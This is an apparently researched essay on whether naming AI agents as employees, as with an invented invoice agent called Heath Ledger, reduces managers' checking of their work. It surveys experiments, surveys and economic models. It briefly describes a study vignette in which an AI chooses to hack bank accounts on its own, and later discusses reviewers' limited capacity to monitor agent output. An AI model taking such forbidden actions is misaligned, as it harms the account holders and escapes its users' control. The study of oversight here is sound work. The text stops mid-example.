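# Does treating AI systems as agents weaken oversight in the organizations that use them?

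## What it means to treat an AI system as an agent, and what oversight involves

Managers at a growing number of companies present AI systems to staff as colleagues instead of software. They give a system a name, a job title or a place on the organization chart, and ask people to work with it and approve what it produces. Many of these systems are AI agents, which take actions over several steps toward a goal as well as returning text to a user. Researchers, consultants and software vendors disagree about whether presenting a system as a colleague makes people check its work less.

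*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example from accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers. A mid-sized firm names its AI system Heath Ledger and lists it on the team's workflow chart as responsible for invoice intake and routing. The system has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews, and staff reach it through a shared inbox or chat thread. When an invoice comes in, the system extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo on anything odd, such as a missing order number or a mismatched price. For routine invoices, it also recommends approving, rejecting or holding the payment. It can ask the submitter for missing papers or schedule an invoice for the next payment run without human involvement, but it cannot release money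 until a human manager signs off.

A manager overseeing an AI system might check an invoice against the order, or might only read the system's memo and click "approve". People disagree about whether giving the system a name, a job title and a place on the organization chart makes the manager more likely to approve without checking.

### The label, the perception, the autonomy and the reliability

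Heath Ledger can differ from ordinary invoice software in four ways, and discussions of "AI employees" tend to run them together:

- What the firm calls the system and where it puts it. Presenting it to staff as a named worker with a role, as opposed to a tool they use, is AI-employee framing.
- What staff think the system is like. This covers perceived autonomy (how far they think it chooses its own goals or means) and mind perception (how far they credit it with thinking and planning, or with feeling).
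- How much the system can in fact do without a person. Heath Ledger can schedule a payment but not release one.
- How often its memos are right.

Agency attribution means seeing or describing a system as an actor that decides and does things, whatever the system can actually do. Only the label and the perception count as agency attribution. Autonomy and error rate are properties of the software, and they would be the same if nobody had named it. Emma Wiles, who led the research, gives an example in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think the mistake is theirs, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made it. A spreadsheet has no autonomy, so that belief would come entirely from the name.

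An employer's label for an AI system can also differ from how staff see it. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) reviews a line of research that began with Nass and colleagues, who found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers even though they know computers have no feelings or motives. Staff may therefore treat a system somewhat like a person even if their employer has never suggested it. Conversely, Wiles and colleagues expect "AI employee" to sound like empty talk in a firm where people use AI only as a personal aid, but to be taken seriously where the firm has built the system into its formal structure.

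Actual autonomy comes in degrees. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a simple scale based on who sets the goal and who picks the means. At the low end a person does both, in the middle the person sets the goal and the system picks the means, and at the high end the system does both. Online participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, with versions that varied who had decided what. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 versus 62 on a 100-point scale). When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen hacking itself, the ratings reversed, to 51 for the user and about 80 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Describing what a system decides for itself can therefore shift responsibility,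 even without giving the system a name or job title. But the user also behaved worse when ordering the hacking, which probably explains some of the reversal.

Workplace studies can't easily separate the effect of treating an AI system as an agent from the effects of its reliability and autonomy. Suppose a firm gives names and places on the organization chart only to the systems that did best in a year of trials, and lets those same systems act with fewer approvals. A researcher then finds that staff look less closely at the named systems. The names might have caused this, but staff might also have noticed, correctly, that these systems rarely err, or may simply have fewer of their decisions to review. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the named systems are also the more reliable and autonomous ones. Wiles and colleagues raise this problem about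 firms in general, which choose both their systems and what to call them. To avoid it, they ran an experiment in which managers reviewed identical drafts described as the work of an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

### Review, escalation and accountability

Oversight of Heath Ledger has three parts. The manager reviews the work by checking the memo against the invoice and the order, escalates anything that needs another person, and answers for the payment once it is made. One part can weaken without the others. For example, a manager may read every invoice carefully and still feel that a wrong payment would be the system's fault.

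People use "escalation" for two different acts. One is asking for a second check, as when the manager sends a packet to a colleague before signing. The other is reporting a problem, as when the manager warns the finance director that the system keeps matching invoices to the wrong orders. More problem reports can mean that people are paying attention or that the system has got worse. More requests for second checks are harder to interpret, because managers may ask for one when they are careful and in doubt, or when they would rather not do the reading. Wiles and colleagues measure only requests for a second check, so their experiment cannot show whether staff report fewer problems. Businesses also say that an agent "escalates" when it hands a decision up to a person. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) describes procurement agents that do this. These handoffs are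 a feature of the system, so they are weak evidence of how alert the staff are.

Accountability can also be either perceived or enforceable. Perceived accountability concerns who people feel is responsible for a piece of work, while enforceable accountability concerns whom an employer can discipline or a court can make pay. A firm can hold monthly performance reviews for Heath Ledger, but it cannot dock the system's wages. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when the AI gets something wrong, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, people at another manager's organization respond to an error by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between perceived and enforceable accountability an "accountability wedge". People assign more of the responsibility to a system that cannot bear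 it, while humans still face the consequences.

Four terms from research on machines and groups will come up repeatedly, and the manager in accounts payable could show any of them.

- Automation bias is following a machine's output, or failing to act because it raised no alarm, in place of one's own checking. The manager pays a duplicate invoice because the memo did not mention it.
- Automation complacency is monitoring a machine too little, typically because it has been reliable. After six months of clean packets, the manager stops opening the attachments.
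- Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.
- Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment to an algorithm that does as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Here the manager catches one bad match and goes back to processing everything by hand.

Automation bias and complacency can occur even when nobody calls the machine an agent. The label seems more likely to affect social loafing, which depends on a sense that somebody else shares the job. Algorithm aversion tends to have the opposite effect, leading people to check the system more or not use it at all.

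People may also check less without making any psychological error. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models a worker who weighs the personal burden of checking AI output against an institution's standards for judging results. Some workers in the model hand over too much and check too little from the institution's point of view, even though they are behaving rationally.

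### How common the practice is

Leaders present AI as staff to make the technology feel less foreign to workers, or to signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers, according to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

In July 2024 Lattice, which sells human-resources software, announced that it would give "digital workers" official employee records, with onboarding, goals, performance metrics and a manager. The announcement included an organization chart that showed a digital worker named Piper as an employee. Lattice dropped the plan three days later, after much confusion about what it meant for human workers, according to 404 Media's *AI Employees Managed Through HR Software Is a Capitalist Fever Dream*. Lattice's chief executive, Sarah Franklin, later said that the public had misread the plan. In HR Brew's *Lattice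 CEO explains big misunderstanding over AI rollout* (2024), she explains that the chart would have shown AI tools in a different color from people, and that the aim was to make clear who is responsible for overseeing them.

Lattice's retreat did not discourage others. By February 2026, the New York bank BNY had 134 "digital employees", and its head of payment operations oversaw nine of them along with thousands of people (Picker and Shah, 2026, *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, CNBC). The digital employees have roles and evaluations but no names. They also have login credentials, an avatar and an employee number, according to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*. Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* reported that one of the earliest types validates payment instructions and has a direct manager, which makes it fairly similar to Heath Ledger. The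 bank's position is that its people are always accountable, but this does not show who the people in payment operations feel is responsible.

BNY also shows how hard it is to study the label alone in a real company. According to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), a digital employee there can be a bundle of several agents with its own login and email address, whereas an ordinary agent performs one specific task. Anyone comparing the bank's digital employees with its other AI tools would therefore be comparing systems that differ in what they can do as well as in what they are called.

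Other firms go further in treating agents as colleagues. An executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues about an agent, given the pseudonym Orion, that has a job description and performance targets and counts as "an equivalent peer on your team". Software vendors encourage this. Okta's *Meet your new digital co-worker* (2026) argues for putting agents on the organization chart, on the grounds that they are neither quite employees nor just tools.

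The best figures on how far the practice has spread come from Wiles and colleagues, who surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on an organization chart or workflow chart. A research firm recruited the respondents through a professional network. All worked in the private sector in the United States, Canada or the European Union, had at least two years' experience, and reviewed documents as part of their jobs. Those in human resources ought to know what is on the chart. But the percentages are shares of managers, not companies, the sample is not random, and charting is most common in large firms and in technology and finance, so 23% is probably too high for workplaces in general. The March 2026 draft dates the survey to January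 2025, which may be a misprint.

A more famous number comes from Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG. In a global executive survey in spring 2025, with 2,102 respondents from 116 countries, 76% said they view agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. This is a measure of perception, and a loose one. Only 35% of organizations in the survey had adopted agentic AI, so many of the people who gave that answer presumably had no agent at work to base it on. When the survey turned to the roles AI plays in organizations now, 11% chose "colleague" and 26% "assistant". And just 10% agreed that AI systems currently have decision-making authority. On the respondents' own account, then, the perception of a coworker is well ahead of the autonomy that the systems have. (BCG had a hand in both surveys, and it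 advises companies on adopting AI.)

There are three main views on how treating an AI system as an agent affects oversight, and they differ on what would happen if the firm renamed Heath Ledger "the invoice tool" tomorrow and changed nothing else. If treating a system as an agent weakens oversight, as Wiles and colleagues argue for firms that already put agents on their org charts, the manager would start catching more errors, because the memo would feel like the manager's own work again. If oversight instead depends on the system's reliability, the manager's workload and the effort of checking, the new name would make no difference, since none of those would have changed. And if the framing does no harm or even helps, as Ransbotham and colleagues imply when they urge firms to supervise agents the way they supervise employees, the firm would gain nothing from the new name and might stop treating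 the system as something that needs a supervisor.

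## The view that it weakens oversight

The researchers who argue most prominently that presenting AI systems as employees weakens oversight also favor AI agents. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, a senior partner at BCG and one of Wiles's co-authors, who does not object to firms naming their systems or putting them on the org chart. He advises firms that do so to expect staff to behave differently and to manage accordingly.

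That advice rests on the claim that if a firm gives Heath Ledger a job title without changing the software, the manager who approves the payments will feel less responsible for them and check them less.

### How a job title could lead to less checking

Wiles and colleagues build their argument from older ideas about accountability and delegation. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. The firm presents the system as an employee, and this changes what approval means. With a tool, the manager signs off their own work. With an employee, the manager supervises someone else's.
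2. Mistakes in someone else's work seem to belong to whoever produced it, so the manager feels less responsible for a wrong payment.
3. People scrutinize more when they expect to answer for a judgment. The manager now expects this less, and so reads less.
4. The system cannot take over the responsibility, because nobody can discipline or sue it.
5. Nobody therefore takes up what the manager has let go, and errors either get through or land on a colleague's desk.

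Wiles told HRD that someone who has ChatGPT draft an email will probably read it before sending, because their own name is at the bottom. A memo from an AI agent called Heath Ledger carries the agent's name, so the person supervising it may feel less need to check it.

But the name is only part of what makes the memo feel like someone else's work. Nobody in accounts payable asks Heath Ledger for a memo. The system processes invoices as they come in, and the manager sees the result. Wiles and colleagues think what matters is that the system holds a role in the production process and the human comes after it as a reviewer. If the firm renamed Heath Ledger "the invoice tool" but kept its place in the workflow, most of that arrangement would remain. A new name alone might therefore restore less checking than the simplest version of the view suggests.

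The link between responsibility and effort comes from a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. Wiles and colleagues conclude from it that people scrutinize inputs more when they expect others to evaluate their judgments. But Lerner and Tetlock concluded more narrowly that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and is interested in how people reached the decision rather than in how it turned out. Otherwise, people tend to say what the audience would like or defend what they have already decided.

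Many approval jobs probably don't meet those conditions. If the finance director never asks how the manager checks invoices, and only complains when a supplier gets paid twice, the manager may not have been reading the invoices very closely anyway. Giving the software a job title would then do little to reduce scrutiny. A manager may also blame the software for a wrong payment and still know that they will have to answer to the finance director for it. The argument works only if blaming the software also makes people expect fewer questions.

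### The accountability wedge

An invented example shows how the accountability wedge, the gap between perceived and enforceable accountability, can open. Suppose a manager used to feel that a duplicate payment would be 70% their own fault, and now puts the figure at 55% and assigns the other 15 points to the AI agent Heath Ledger. The firm can still discipline only the manager or another employee. The manager has shifted 15 points of blame to software that the threat of discipline can't influence. As Kropp told Rogelberg, AI "can't be hired or fired", so some human has to be responsible for the process.

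A human subordinate, by contrast, can take on responsibility that the manager gives up. A junior accountant who expects to be blamed for a bad memo has a reason to check it before passing it up, so the total amount of care in the department might not change much. The accuracy of software doesn't depend on who gets the blame, so if the manager becomes less careful, the system doesn't make up for it.

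"Nobody takes up the responsibility" is a little too strong. The team that configured the system could take it, or the vendor could under its contract. The gap in responsibility exists where a firm has not decided who is responsible, or where the person clicking "approve" does not know what the firm decided.

O’Donnell (2026) warns in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* that as agents spread into health care, warfare and government, they may become convenient to blame for failures caused by bad human decisions. This is mostly a claim about what institutions do after something has gone wrong. It could be true even if every reviewer checked as carefully as ever, so evidence for it would not show that reviewers have become careless.

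The theory also has trouble explaining how managers treat human subordinates. The argument about supervising someone else's work applies equally to a human junior, who is if anything a better target for blame, so managers would be expected to check a junior's drafts lightly too. In the managers' experiment they did not. Wiles and colleagues conclude that AI employees occupy a "hybrid position", in which managers treat them neither like tools nor like human workers.

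Wiles and colleagues point out that an organization can reward, sanction, train or reassign a human, which suggests a possible reason for this. Checking a person's work catches the error and also teaches the person not to repeat it. Managers have had years of practice at this, and their own bosses judge them on how their people perform. But a manager who finds a mismatched price in Heath Ledger's memo may fix only that one invoice, unless someone can adjust the system. The argument needs an explanation like this one, which seems plausible to me as an account of office life, but the experiment did not test it.

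### Keeping the right to approve while losing control

Wiles and colleagues also use the distinction between formal and real authority, which the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it and tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss who knows only what is in a subordinate's proposal can do little except accept it, so in practice the subordinate makes the decision.

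Heath Ledger cannot release money, so the manager keeps formal authority over every payment. But a manager who reads only the memo knows only what the system extracted. If the system fails to notice that a supplier has billed twice for one delivery, the memo lists no discrepancy and recommends approval, so the manager sees no reason to refuse.

Aghion and Tirole's model also shows when a boss will bother to investigate. Let B be what the right decision is worth to the boss, e the chance that the subordinate has found a workable proposal, and α how far that proposal serves the boss's interests (1 if the two want exactly the same thing). A boss who investigates successfully gets B. A boss who accepts the proposal unread gets αeB on average. The gain from investigating is therefore:

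B − αeB = (1 − αe)B

Suppose the right decision on an invoice is worth $100 to the manager, who thinks that accepting Heath Ledger's recommendation without reading the invoice captures 95% of that value. Reading the invoice is then worth $5. If the manager thought the figure was 70%, reading it would be worth $30.

The subordinate's name appears nowhere in that formula, so a label can matter only by changing one of the quantities in the manager's mind. There are two ways this could happen:

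- **Trust.** A place on the org chart makes the system look vetted, so the manager's estimate of αe goes up even though the software errs as often as before. HRD describes something like this, reporting that managers tend to assume their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee.
- **Disowning.** If a wrong payment is the system's fault, avoiding one is worth less to the manager personally, so B goes down. Wiles leans this way, telling HRD that managers don't necessarily think the work is so good, and that their attitude is closer to "it's already not my job".

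Managers would read less of an AI system's work if they trusted the system more or if they stopped seeing the work as their own. Greater trust should give them less reason to ask a colleague for a second check, while disowning work they still have to sign for should give them more. In the experiment, these requests rose among managers whose firms put AI agents on the organization chart, which fits the second explanation better.

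People can also lose real authority through routine. Wiles and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Callen Anthony, who found that professionals may use an analytical technology without understanding its calculations, relying instead on validation routines that make it seem legitimate. Clicking "approve" on a tidy memo could become such a routine, whether or not anyone has called the software an employee.

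### What social loafing adds

Social psychology offers a separate reason to expect less effort. In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed what they called the collective effort model, which says that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their own effort to help produce an outcome they value. Several conditions weaken that expectation, and an AI colleague meets some of them better than others:

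- **Nobody can identify individual contributions.** Heath Ledger meets this condition only partly. The manager's name is on the approval, so everyone knows who signed. What others usually can't see is whether the manager opened the invoice first. Bringing in a colleague for a second check blurs things further, because two people have then approved the same packet.
- **One's own contribution seems redundant.** An AI colleague meets this easily. By the time the manager sees the packet, the system has already matched the invoice to the order, and doing it again seems to add nothing.
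- **The partner seems capable.** This depends on the system's record and on what the manager makes of it. A manager who caught three bad matches last week has little reason to coast. People in loafing experiments have sometimes even worked harder to make up for a partner they expected to do badly.

Ordinary invoice software can also be very capable and make a manager's checking redundant. The label might add the sense of having a partner. People loaf when they share a task with someone, and a spreadsheet is not obviously someone. The theory therefore supports this view only if staff see Heath Ledger as sharing the job. If they would relax just as much with an unnamed program, the label has no effect on their vigilance.

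### Why the org chart matters

Some versions of the view concern only the words leaders use. Smith (2026), in *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame*, reports the opinion of Kathy Gersch, who runs the change-management consultancy Kotter, that the way leaders describe AI agents influences how critically their teams examine the output. On this version, a chief executive who calls an AI agent a teammate in speeches has already weakened oversight somewhat.

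Wiles and colleagues make a narrower claim that depends on formal structure, which they identify by a place on the org chart or workflow chart. They rely on a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan on how formal structures shape what people in an organization take for granted.

A manager who blames a mistake on an AI agent called Heath Ledger is protected only if the finance director accepts the excuse. The director would probably reject it in a firm that uses AI as a writing aid, but if the workflow chart lists Heath Ledger as responsible for invoice intake, the manager can point to the chart. Wiles therefore treats giving an agent a formal role as a governance decision, not just a choice of words, in the abstract for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026).

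Meyer and Rowan's paper only partly supports this view, however. Much of it is about structures that organizations adopt to look legitimate to outsiders and keep separate from the actual work. A chart that a firm drew up to impress investors might not affect accounts payable at all. But they also argued that such organizations avoid inspecting work closely and assume that everyone is doing their job, which is very close to what worries Wiles and Kropp.

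The experiment's effects showed up among managers whose firms list AI agents on their org charts. This was not the primary subgroup comparison that Wiles and colleagues had registered in advance, which is another, statistical reason for caution. The hypothesis that the effects depend on this practice is reasonable and has some support, but it would be more convincing if a new study tested it directly and found the same thing.

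### What the view predicts

The predictions below apply to firms that build the label into their formal structure. They compare the same work from the same system when it is presented as an employee's and when it is presented as a tool's.

| Part of oversight | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Managers catch fewer errors | Managers catch just as many errors |
| Asking for a second check | Requests rise | Requests fall along with checking, which would point to greater trust in the system |
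| Reporting a problem | Reports fall | Reports stay level or rise, although the system errs no more often |
| Perceived accountability | Responsibility moves from the manager to the system | Managers check less but feel as responsible as before |
| Enforceable accountability | Nothing changes, and humans still face the consequences | Employers routinely excuse managers because an AI employee did the work |

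Asking for a second check is normally a sign of care, but it may also be a way to shift responsibility. Wiles and colleagues call this pattern a "hot potato" effect in a later version of their paper. The request leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone, and may reduce the manager's share of the blame if something goes wrong. Kropp described it to Rogelberg as "passing the buck", which creates extra work for somebody else. The request could still help the firm if the colleague reads the invoice properly. The researchers did not observe what happened after the request, so they cannot say whether the second reviewer makes up for the first.

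The prediction that people will report fewer problems is the weakest, and nobody in this camp has tested it. Wiles, speaking to HRD, feared that everyone would end up saying "the agent did it, that's not my problem", and people who think that way have little reason to warn anyone. But complaining about software carries little social risk. A clerk who would hesitate to report a colleague for repeated mistakes might readily report an AI agent, and in that case the framing would bring more problems to light.

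Trust or loafing could also reduce error-catching, so a drop alone would not confirm the whole argument. If a shift in responsibility is the cause, the managers who assign the most responsibility to the system should check its work least. Telling managers plainly that they are responsible for every payment Heath Ledger prepares should also make them check more again. If it doesn't, their workload or the system's track record becomes a more likely explanation.

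## The view that reliability, workload and the cost of checking are to blame

Pilots and control-room operators were failing to check machines decades before any company put software on an organization chart, and no employer had asked them to think of an autopilot as a colleague. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to today's agents. A manager who stops reading the invoices behind Heath Ledger's memos may be doing the same thing, and if so, would do it just as readily if the program were called "the invoice tool".

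### How people stop watching a machine that works

Trust grows with each check that finds no errors. Suppose the manager opens the first hundred packets and finds every memo correct. The next one will probably be correct too, so opening it seems less worthwhile, and at some point the manager stops. After that, the manager no longer finds out whether the memos are correct. If a software update makes the system worse at matching orders, the memos will look as tidy as before, and only someone who opens the invoices will notice.

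Research on complacency broadly fits this story. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring how prone people are to it, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when the system does not explain what it is doing, and it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment that the paper describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then they did worse than people who performed the task by hand, so a machine's involvement seems to cost some vigilance however good or bad the machine is. (Experiments on inspecting work after a reliable partner, human or machine, bear on this too.)

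Rare errors are hard to catch, even for someone who is trying. Since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, psychologists have found that people get worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours also tend to underestimate the possibility of failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. But trust in the system is probably not the only reason people miss errors. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was, which suggests that the tedium of monitoring also contributes.

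People also pay less attention when they have other things to do. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians who use imperfect decision-support software are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks, and their shift is ending. A manager approving payments late on the last day of the month is in much the same position. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* attributes automation bias partly to a preference for the least mental effort, but also notes that people under a heavy workload often decide consciously to rely on automation they know to be imperfect.

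This evidence shows that people neglect to check machines even when their employer hasn't given the machines a label. It shows less about how those people saw the machines. People apply social rules to computers unprompted, and the paper on clinical safety suggests that clinicians who accept automated advice may be transferring responsibility for the decision to the machine. Some of the disowning of responsibility that Wiles and colleagues attribute to job titles might therefore also happen with software that has no title.

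### A worker who checks too little for good reasons

*Delegation and Verification under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, leaves out psychology. The worker in their basic model knows exactly how good the AI is and does whatever benefits them most. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's output, each between 0 and 1. If checking exposes an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

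Let w be the worker's chance of getting a task right, a the AI's chance, and φ(s) the chance that checking exposes an AI error. The task then ends well with probability

P = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

The first term covers work done by hand, the second covers AI output that was right to begin with, and the third covers AI errors that the worker caught and fixed. If doing the task by hand costs M, checking costs K(s), and running the AI costs nothing, the expected cost is

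cost = (1 − d)M + d[K(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)M]

The worker gains b from a success, loses l from a failure, and bears the whole cost. The institution has larger stakes, B and L, and typically feels only a fraction ξ of the cost:

worker's payoff = bP − l(1 − P) − cost

institution's payoff = BP − L(1 − P) − ξ × cost

The institution and the person checking the AI's work both want the task done right, but the institution cares more about the result and less about the effort of checking. This difference is enough to make the person check too little.

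In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker (8 gained plus 6 not lost) and 26 more to the institution, which counts 30% of the worker's effort. If the effort of doing a task by hand counts as a loss of 2.5 units for the worker, handing it over and approving the result unread saves the worker 2.5 units. It also lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which loses the worker 1.4 units, so the worker comes out 1.1 ahead without making a mistake or holding a false belief about the AI. The institution loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gets back only 0.75 from the saved effort, a net loss of 1.85.

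This worker could also hand the task over and check the result. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how good the worker is at finding errors, which the model represents on a scale from 0 to 1. With these values, a worker who scores below about 0.18 does best not to check at all. Above that, the best level of checking effort rises from zero as ability increases.

Faster workers can switch more abruptly. Suppose doing the task by hand takes only 1 unit. Approving AI output unread then saves 1 unit but loses 1.4. Handing work over is worthwhile only for workers who can catch enough of the AI's errors by checking, which requires an ability of about 0.35. A worker at 0.34 does every task by hand, while a worker at 0.36 hands over every task and puts considerable effort into checking. Nobody in the model splits the work, because the worker's payoff is linear in d, so if handing over one task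 in ten is better than doing it by hand, handing over all ten is better still.

The slightly better checker is also slightly worse for the institution here. This worker's success rate falls from 75% to about 74%. The saved effort makes up for that loss for the worker, but not for the institution.

It is unclear how abrupt the change would be in a real office. When the model includes an added cost that rises with the square of d, some workers hand over only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. In another variation, the first bit of checking takes disproportionate effort, as it might for a manager who has to find the purchase order before comparing anything. Checking then jumps from nothing to a substantial amount instead of starting gradually. In both versions, some workers still hand over work when the institution would rather they didn't.

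In this model, a better AI system can make results worse. If the faster worker's checking ability is only 0.1 and the AI's success rate is 65%, the worker does everything by hand and gets 75% right. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses 0.7 units by approving its output unread but saves 1. The worker therefore hands everything over and approves it unread, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%.

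Workload has a similar effect. Without enough time to do tasks carefully by hand, a worker who is poor at checking will approve the AI's output unread. Overestimating the AI also leads more workers to delegate when they shouldn't.

The authors show how to fit the model to real data using chest X-ray diagnoses from one clinician. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's output did so in 15, in about a third less time. These results are consistent with trading some accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The authors present the exercise as an illustration, not a test, so the model shows that rational under-checking is possible but not how common it is.

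### Why rarer errors make checking harder to reward

A firm might encourage people to check the AI's work by paying them for accurate results. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this incentive weakens as AI improves, because checking changes the result only when the AI has made an error. If the AI makes errors on 10% of tasks, checking affects whether a worker earns a bonus for correct output one time in ten. At an error rate of 1%, it does so one time in a hundred, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to motivate the same effort.

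More generally, if pay rises in proportion to accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under more elaborate payment rules that still depend only on accuracy, the amount needed may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result extends earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, who called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

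Few finance managers get a bonus for each correct approval, but the incentive to check shrinks in the same way for a manager who worries only about being blamed for a wrong payment. When wrong payments become ten times rarer, reading the invoice saves the manager from blame a tenth as often.

Checking less may also be the right response to a better system. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either take more care over each project or complete more projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges its ability correctly spends less effort on each project and finishes more of them, and total performance rises. If workers underestimate the AI, performance still rises, but more slowly. If they overestimate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total performance.

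A study that finds people checking less therefore shows a failure of oversight only if it also shows that the errors they missed did more harm than the time they saved was worth.

### When agents produce more than people can read

In these models the worker decides how much to check, but in practice there may be too much output to check carefully. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people overseeing agents face repeated requests for permission and long streams of intermediate actions that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. People who click through enough permission requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a first-hand account. Its authors could not review work as fast as their agents produced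 it, and observe that a person can now "sign off on far more than they have read".

The most extreme figures come from companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have disclosed about the agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic has also reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a reason to involve people less. But the low review rate reflects how Anthropic designed its monitoring, in which other AI systems first filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, so it isn't evidence that anyone skipped a required review.

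Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that, in teams that use agents to write software, an approval means somebody has understood the change only while the reviewer can keep up with the agents. Once the agents get far enough ahead, the reviewer has too little time to understand each change and starts to rely on proxies, such as a pass from automated tests, but the record shows the same approval. In their account, adding more automated tests increases this reliance because a test result is quicker to read than code.

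Nobody in this account has broken a rule or been lazy. But the argument is conceptual, and Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on where the threshold lies or whether review collapses there instead of gradually getting worse.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) multiplies the number of items by the time each one needs and compares the result with the hours reviewers have. If the work exceeds those hours, reviewers either leave some items unread or read each one less carefully, and they become less likely to catch an error.

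Suppose a team handles 1,000 invoices a month, the AI system makes an error on 10% of them, and reviewers catch half of the errors. They catch 50 and miss 50. If the volume doubles with the same staff and reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors, they still catch 50 but now miss 150. A finance director who tracks only the errors caught would see no change.

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Time pressure seems to weaken review there even though no AI system is involved.

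Naito applies the argument to institutions where outsiders can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices, courts and journals. It fits less well where an institution controls the volume, as a hospital does with its caseload, because extra staff and training may keep up. Accounts payable is more like the hospital, since the number of invoices depends largely on what the firm buys. If the manager has more packets than anyone could read, the firm has probably chosen not to hire another reviewer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests why firms might choose this. The cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which still depends on scarce experts, so firms are increasingly tempted to deploy systems without verification.

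A firm's staffing decisions might also depend on how its leaders see the system. If they think of Heath Ledger as a new member of staff, they may decide not to replace a clerk who leaves, or give the manager twice as many packets. The manager would then miss errors because of a workload that resulted from the framing. The papers on volume don't test for this.

There is also little direct evidence about the newest systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code, and that checking work has to take less effort than accepting it uncritically. But it acknowledges that nearly all the oversight research it uses predates agents that work for long periods.

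### How a label and an error rate can have the same effect

This view and the view that job titles weaken oversight can both be true. Suppose a manager checks a packet whenever doing so is worth more to the manager personally than it costs:

felt share of the loss × error rate × chance of catching an error × loss > cost of checking

In this example, a wrong payment costs the firm $400, a check catches half of all errors, and checking a packet takes $9 worth of the manager's time. The felt share is the part of the loss that the manager regards as their own. All the values are invented except two of the felt shares, which are close to those in the managers' experiment. Wiles and colleagues report that, among managers whose firms list AI agents on an organization or workflow chart, those who thought a tool had drafted the documents assigned themselves 51% of the accountability. The AI-employee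 label lowered that to about 42%.

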